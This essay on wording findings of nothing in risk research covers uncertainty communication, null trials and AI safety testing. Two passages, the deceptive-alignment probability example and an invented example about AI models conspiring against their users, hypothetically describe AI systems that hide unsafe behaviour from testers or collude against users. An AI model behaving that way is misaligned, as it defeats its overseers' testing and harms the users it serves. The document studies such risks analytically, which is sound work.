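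## How to word a finding of nothing, and what the wording costs

In several of these cases, the sentence that people repeated left out known information that readers needed. The WHO knew that its "no clear evidence" rested on 41 confirmed cases. Hong and colleagues knew that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Anthropic knew that its estimate of the speed-up was just under two when it published "not yet". A fixed list of things to report would make such omissions harder.

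### Six things to report

Authors who have looked for a danger, or for an argument that one exists, and found nothing should report:

1. what they looked for, and how large or frequent it would have to be to matter;
2. how hard they looked, and how likely they were to find it if it was there;
3. what they found, including anything that nearly convinced them;
4. what remains possible, as a range or an upper bound;
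5. how probable they think the danger is and, separately, how good the evidence is;
6. what would change their minds, in either direction.

The second item is the hardest. Testers can measure it by running their test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and experimenters can calculate their statistical power, but people who search for arguments have to guess. Even a rough guess is useful, because readers can learn very little from a search if they don't know whether its chance of success was 5% or 95%.

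The fifth item separates likelihood from confidence. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* makes a similar distinction. If an estimate rests on hardly any data, a government might pay for a study first.

### Why the judgment goes first

Authors can work through the list in order but should print the fifth item first, because many readers will see only a headline or an opening sentence. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles and news stories on the same research. When a press release exaggerated what an animal study meant for people, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the press release did not. This suggests that journalists keep close to the text they receive, though it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration.

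In a 2019 trial with 312 press releases, Rachel Adams and colleagues found that when a press release warned that a study could not show cause and effect, only about a fifth of the news stories repeated the warning. Press releases with such warnings were no less likely to get coverage, so researchers lose little by including them. A caveat in its own sentence is easy to cut, but a sentence that contains both the finding and the caveat, such as "X is unlikely, though hardly anyone has looked", is harder to shorten without changing its meaning.

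Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reported in 2014 that misleading headlines affected readers' conclusions even when they read the whole article.

Many people now read AI-written summaries, which can lose the same details. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if, for example, it turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, or changed "the treatment worked" to "the treatment works". Three of the models did this in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. A change of tense matters a great deal for a null result, because changing "AI did not help the novices" to "AI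 does not help novices" extends the claim beyond the one trial.

These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a closely related weakness. It tested three small language models on questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, using evidence in which no title did. Sometimes the evidence was the conference's full index, which justifies answering "no", and sometimes it was only the top 20 search results, which don't. Without special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence was incomplete or covered the wrong thing.

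Min and colleagues also varied how plainly the text described its own completeness. They explained the rule to the models, told them to reason step by step, and scored them on pairs in which one list was complete and the other partial. The models got both lists right 95% to 100% of the time when the text stated which was complete, but only 6% to 15% of the time when they had to infer it from the kind of source. When inferring, they usually recognised the complete lists but also treated the partial ones as complete. Larger models might infer more, but authors can avoid the problem by stating how complete their search was.

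### Three invented examples

Suppose a research group writes, "We know of no compelling argument that AI models will conspire with one another against their users." It began with a 15% estimate that they would do so within ten years. It thinks that if this is true, there is a 50% chance that a convincing argument already exists and an 80% chance that it would have found it. The search therefore had a 40% chance of success, and its failure lowers the estimate to about 10%. The group could write:

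> We think AI models probably will not conspire with one another against their users by 2036. We put the chance that they will at about 10%, which is largely a matter of judgment. Over six months we read 60 papers and interviewed 15 researchers, five of whom expect it to happen. We found seven arguments that it will. None convinces us, though two would be much stronger if models could recognise copies of themselves. If the danger is real, we had about a 40% chance of finding a convincing argument for it. We also know of no convincing argument that it will not happen. Our estimate would at least double if models conspired unprompted in an experiment, and would fall below 5% if several good experiments failed to produce this.

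The second group ran an experiment and writes, "We found no evidence that using a chatbot makes people easier to scam." It could write:

> A month of chatbot use probably does not make people much easier to scam, but our experiment was too small to settle the question. Our fake scam email fooled 24 of 200 chatbot users and 22 of 200 other people. The true effect could plausibly range from 5 percentage points fewer victims to 7 points more. We had decided beforehand that an increase of 5 points would matter, but we had only about a 30% chance of detecting one that size. We think there is about a 10% chance that the true increase is at least that large. A trial with 1,500 people would probably detect a 5-point increase.

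The 10% is based on the data alone, with no prior view about the size of the effect. A group with good reason to expect no effect could give a lower figure and explain why.

In the third case, nobody has studied the question. The original sentence is "There is no evidence that AI agents trading electricity could cause a blackout."

> Nobody has studied whether AI agents that trade electricity could cause a blackout. We searched three research databases on 1 December 2026 and found no experiments, simulations or incident reports. We guess that the chance of such a blackout in the next five years is between 1% and 10%, based mainly on how often automated trading has disrupted financial markets. The evidence for this guess is poor. A simulation would take a few months and could raise or lower our estimate a lot.

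Here the first sentence describes the state of research, because there is barely a judgment to report. If it gave a range such as "between 1% and 10%", people would quote that as a finding.

The replacements are much longer than the originals. For a headline or a list of key findings, authors can use the first sentence alone. Some common phrases also have short replacements:

| Common phrase | Likely misreading | Possible replacement |
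|---|---|---|
| "We know of no compelling argument that X" | Experts think X is false | "We think X has about a 10% chance. We looked for six months and no argument convinced us" |
| "There is no evidence that X" | Studies show X is false | "Nobody has studied X", or "Three trials make an effect above 2% unlikely" |
| "No significant difference" | The two are the same | "The difference could be anywhere from −5 to +7 points" |
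| "No harmful outputs were observed" | The model is safe | "None of 520 answers was harmful, so a rate above 1 in 174 is unlikely for such requests" |
| "We cannot rule out X" | X is likely, or somebody found it | "We put X at about 5%. Our test would miss it half the time" |
| "We have low confidence that X" | X is probably false | "We lean towards X, at about 60%, but the evidence is weak" |
| "Not yet above the threshold" | Well below it | "Our best estimate is 1.9, and the threshold is 2" |

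### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting what they don't know will make readers stop trusting them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this with short texts about unemployment, tigers and global warming. In the first experiment, 1,122 people saw a figure alone, with a range, or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower", then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

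| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four such experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while adding a vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the live BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment was 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered, the two groups had about the same trust in the figure and in the statisticians.

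In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reliably lowered trust in the source, by 0.12. In a second study, in Britain, trust in the number followed much the same pattern for a forecast as for a current figure.

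Two later papers pooled many more experiments. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect on trust across 28 studies. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting that experts disagree slightly lowered it, by 0.12. Publishing the range of a panel's estimates may therefore slightly reduce trust in the panel.

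Admitting uncertainty early may also help authors keep some trust if they turn out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Their trust in the representative fell less if the original message had mentioned uncertainty.

None of this is direct evidence of how readers react to a report that someone looked for a danger and found nothing. Most of the studies Dries and colleagues reviewed used fictitious sources, and readers may react differently to a company they already distrust. Still, the results favour the fourth item on the list. Authors should give a range if they have one, and avoid vague admissions such as "some uncertainty remains".

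When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not reliably see the number as more or less certain. They seem to notice that a range is there without judging whether it is wide. The report on the chatbot experiment should therefore explain that the range includes effects large enough to matter, because many readers won't work this out from "−5 to +7".

### Whether a fear can survive every test

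No test lowers an upper bound to zero, so someone who fears a danger can always reply that the authors have not ruled it out. Authors who report a bound every time may seem to confirm this.

A bound does at least give people a reason to worry less. If a model passes a test with ten times as many independent prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about ten times lower. Someone who is just as worried after the larger test is either worried about something the prompts don't measure or not responding to evidence. The sixth item on the list helps to tell these apart, because it requires people to name a result that would reassure them. Authors should also decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, so that nobody can keep lowering the threshold after each clean result.

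*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes close to making the fear of deceptive AI untestable. Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, notes that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, "so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". A deceptively aligned model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being openly harmful and a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that a test catches every openly harmful model and no deceptive ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive rises from 10% to about 11%, so Navaie's statement is technically correct. But the chance that it is dangerous in either way falls from 20% to about 11%. Earl Warren overlooked the same kind of fall in 1942, when he treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans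 as an ominous sign.

### When ignorance becomes reassurance

Readers can also treat uncertainty as a reason to relax. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the reasoning that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that society should "take the plunge".

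Alexander considers three ways to rescue the argument. The first is that new inventions have a very low base rate of killing everyone. He answers that the rate is near 0% if you count the perhaps a hundred major inventions people have survived, but near 100% if you count the about a dozen species of human ancestor that were replaced by a more intelligent successor. Neither comparison fits AI well, and anyone who uses one has to argue for it over the other. The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But anyone can add outcomes to the list, and its length doesn't show how probable each one is. The third is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it, which is how people understood "no evidence" of human-to-human transmission in January 2020.

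Alexander quotes a better part of Cowen's argument but does not answer it directly. Cowen points out that it is much easier to describe how AI could destroy everything than to describe how a changed society would hold together, so people who keep thinking about the future become more pessimistic. If so, persuasive arguments for disaster would exist whether or not disaster was likely, and finding one should worry people less than it seems to. That still leaves open how probable the danger is. Cowen called it "a distant possibility", and Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, complained that this could mean almost any number.

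Alexander also goes too far when he writes that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. If a danger has three possible causes and only one can be the real cause, a person who knows nothing about them can't give each 50%. The probability depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, and someone who knows nothing still has to choose how to divide them.

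Some experiments suggest that admitting evidence is weak discourages action. In 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication* that people were less willing to wear eye protection against COVID-19 if they had read that the evidence for it was low quality rather than high quality. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, a 2025 report of trials in Norway and the United States, describes a similar effect for wearing glasses. It is reasonable to be less keen on a precaution that may not work. But it would be a mistake to respond the same way to weak evidence about a danger, because the danger could be larger than anyone thinks.

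Authors can make this mistake less likely by giving their own probability, even a rough one. Some readers take "nobody knows" as permission to carry on, and others take it as a reason to panic. "Between 1% and 10%, and nobody has checked" is more likely to make them ask how much work checking would take.

### Numbers for things that have never happened

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no good set of past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so they rely on personal judgment, which nobody can show is accurate for such rare events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups' estimates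 remained far apart after months of discussion.

Waiting a decade is also unlikely to settle who is right. If one person gives a catastrophe a 2% chance in the next decade and another gives it 0.2%, then the probability of a decade without one is 98% under the first estimate and 99.8% under the second. The likelihood ratio is about 0.98, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence for either estimate over the other.

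These are good reasons to distrust a single figure such as 2.4%, but weaker reasons to use words instead. "Unlikely" would have covered both groups in the tournament and hidden an eightfold disagreement that readers can see in the numbers. The phrase "a serious possibility" hid a similar disagreement among Kent's colleagues.

The IPCC's rule against giving probabilities when the evidence is poor suits a body that publishes hundreds of findings, most of which nobody has to act on immediately. But a government that has to decide now will use some probability whether or not the authors supply one, and their estimate is probably better than one a minister infers from the tone of a sentence. The authors can give a wide range, label it as a guess and say what it rests on. If the best decision is the same at both ends of the range, the false precision does no harm, and if it differs, the government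 has learned that it needs better evidence.

### Who has to prove what

People who want evidence before action often quote Sagan's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They can point out that imaginable dangers are unlimited, that precautions cost money and delay useful technology, and that a government that acted on every danger it could not rule out would do nothing else. Cowen adds that societies have benefited greatly from technologies whose effects nobody could predict.

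Those who disagree say that some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them. Navaie quotes Bengio's demand for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and argues that researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. Aircraft makers already work this way, and aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie accepts that nobody could calculate a similar figure for AI, because there are no long records of failures and the systems keep changing.

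Both sides are partly arguing about costs. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and a ban that would prevent it costs $50 billion. The ban would prevent $10 billion of damage on average, so it isn't worth its cost. Now suppose a $1 billion study would reveal in time whether the danger was real. There is a 1% chance that the study would lead the government to impose the $50 billion ban and avoid $1 trillion of damage. That chance is worth $9.5 billion on average, far more than the study costs. "We have no evidence of this danger" is therefore a fair objection to the ban but a poor one to the study.

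If the chance were 1 in 10,000, even the study would not be worth its price. People who worry about a danger therefore need some argument that it is more probable than the many others they could have worried about. They need much less evidence to justify a cheap or reversible measure than an expensive and permanent one.

The calculation breaks down if the possible harm has no limit, because any probability above zero would justify any expense. Navaie comes close to this position by calling any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure "presumptively unacceptable" until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Navaie also acknowledges in the same paper that no finite set of tests could fully assure the safety of a general-purpose AI system. A developer could therefore never meet the first standard by testing alone, and somebody would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

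Which side bears the burden of proof should not affect the probability estimate, as it did for the analysts who studied Iraq. Authors can give their estimate in one sentence and their recommendation in another, so that a reader who rejects the recommendation can still use the estimate.

### A code for alignment research

Navaie's main proposal is a code of eight principles for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). As in the six items above, researchers would state what a result does and does not imply, describe the remaining risk and the findings that would prove them wrong, and say what new evidence should make readers revisit the conclusion. The code also calls for an independent team to try to refute any major safety claim. The six items don't include this test, and better wording can't replace it.

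Navaie read ten alignment papers to see how far researchers already do these things. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The 95% upper bound on the share of papers citing any such check is 27.8%, and Navaie concludes from this that independent verification "cannot be common" in the field.

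This is itself a finding of nothing, and the six items help in judging its strength. If a quarter of alignment papers cited an outside check, ten papers chosen at random would include none about 6% of the time. If a tenth did, this would happen 35% of the time. The search could also have missed many checks, because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, when the original paper can no longer mention it. The pilot is therefore fair evidence that papers seldom report an outside check when they are published, but weak evidence about whether anyone checks them later. Navaie classified the papers alone and describes the results as indicative. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two readers, is under way.

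The results of a separate audit of eight influential papers are more mixed. Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every area of research, but the published average is zero only for the red-teaming papers and between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in the other three areas. All four areas did score zero for keeping a structured record of what remains unknown. Researchers seem willing to write a paragraph about limitations but not to list their assumptions and estimate the remaining risk.

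The code would take time and money, and a company that adopted it alone might fall behind competitors that did not. Navaie therefore makes the requirements stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an idea would only have to label guesses as guesses, record the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a company using a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow nearly all of it. Conferences could require the code for important safety claims, and funders could spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets paying outsiders to attack well-known results.

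The six items take much less work, since authors usually have most of the information already. But they create a similar problem between competitors. A company that writes "a failure rate above 1 in 174 is unlikely" may look less safe than a rival that ran ten prompts and wrote "no harmful outputs were observed". If regulators or customers asked both companies how many tests they ran, the rival would have to disclose its ten prompts, which only support an upper bound of about 1 in 4.
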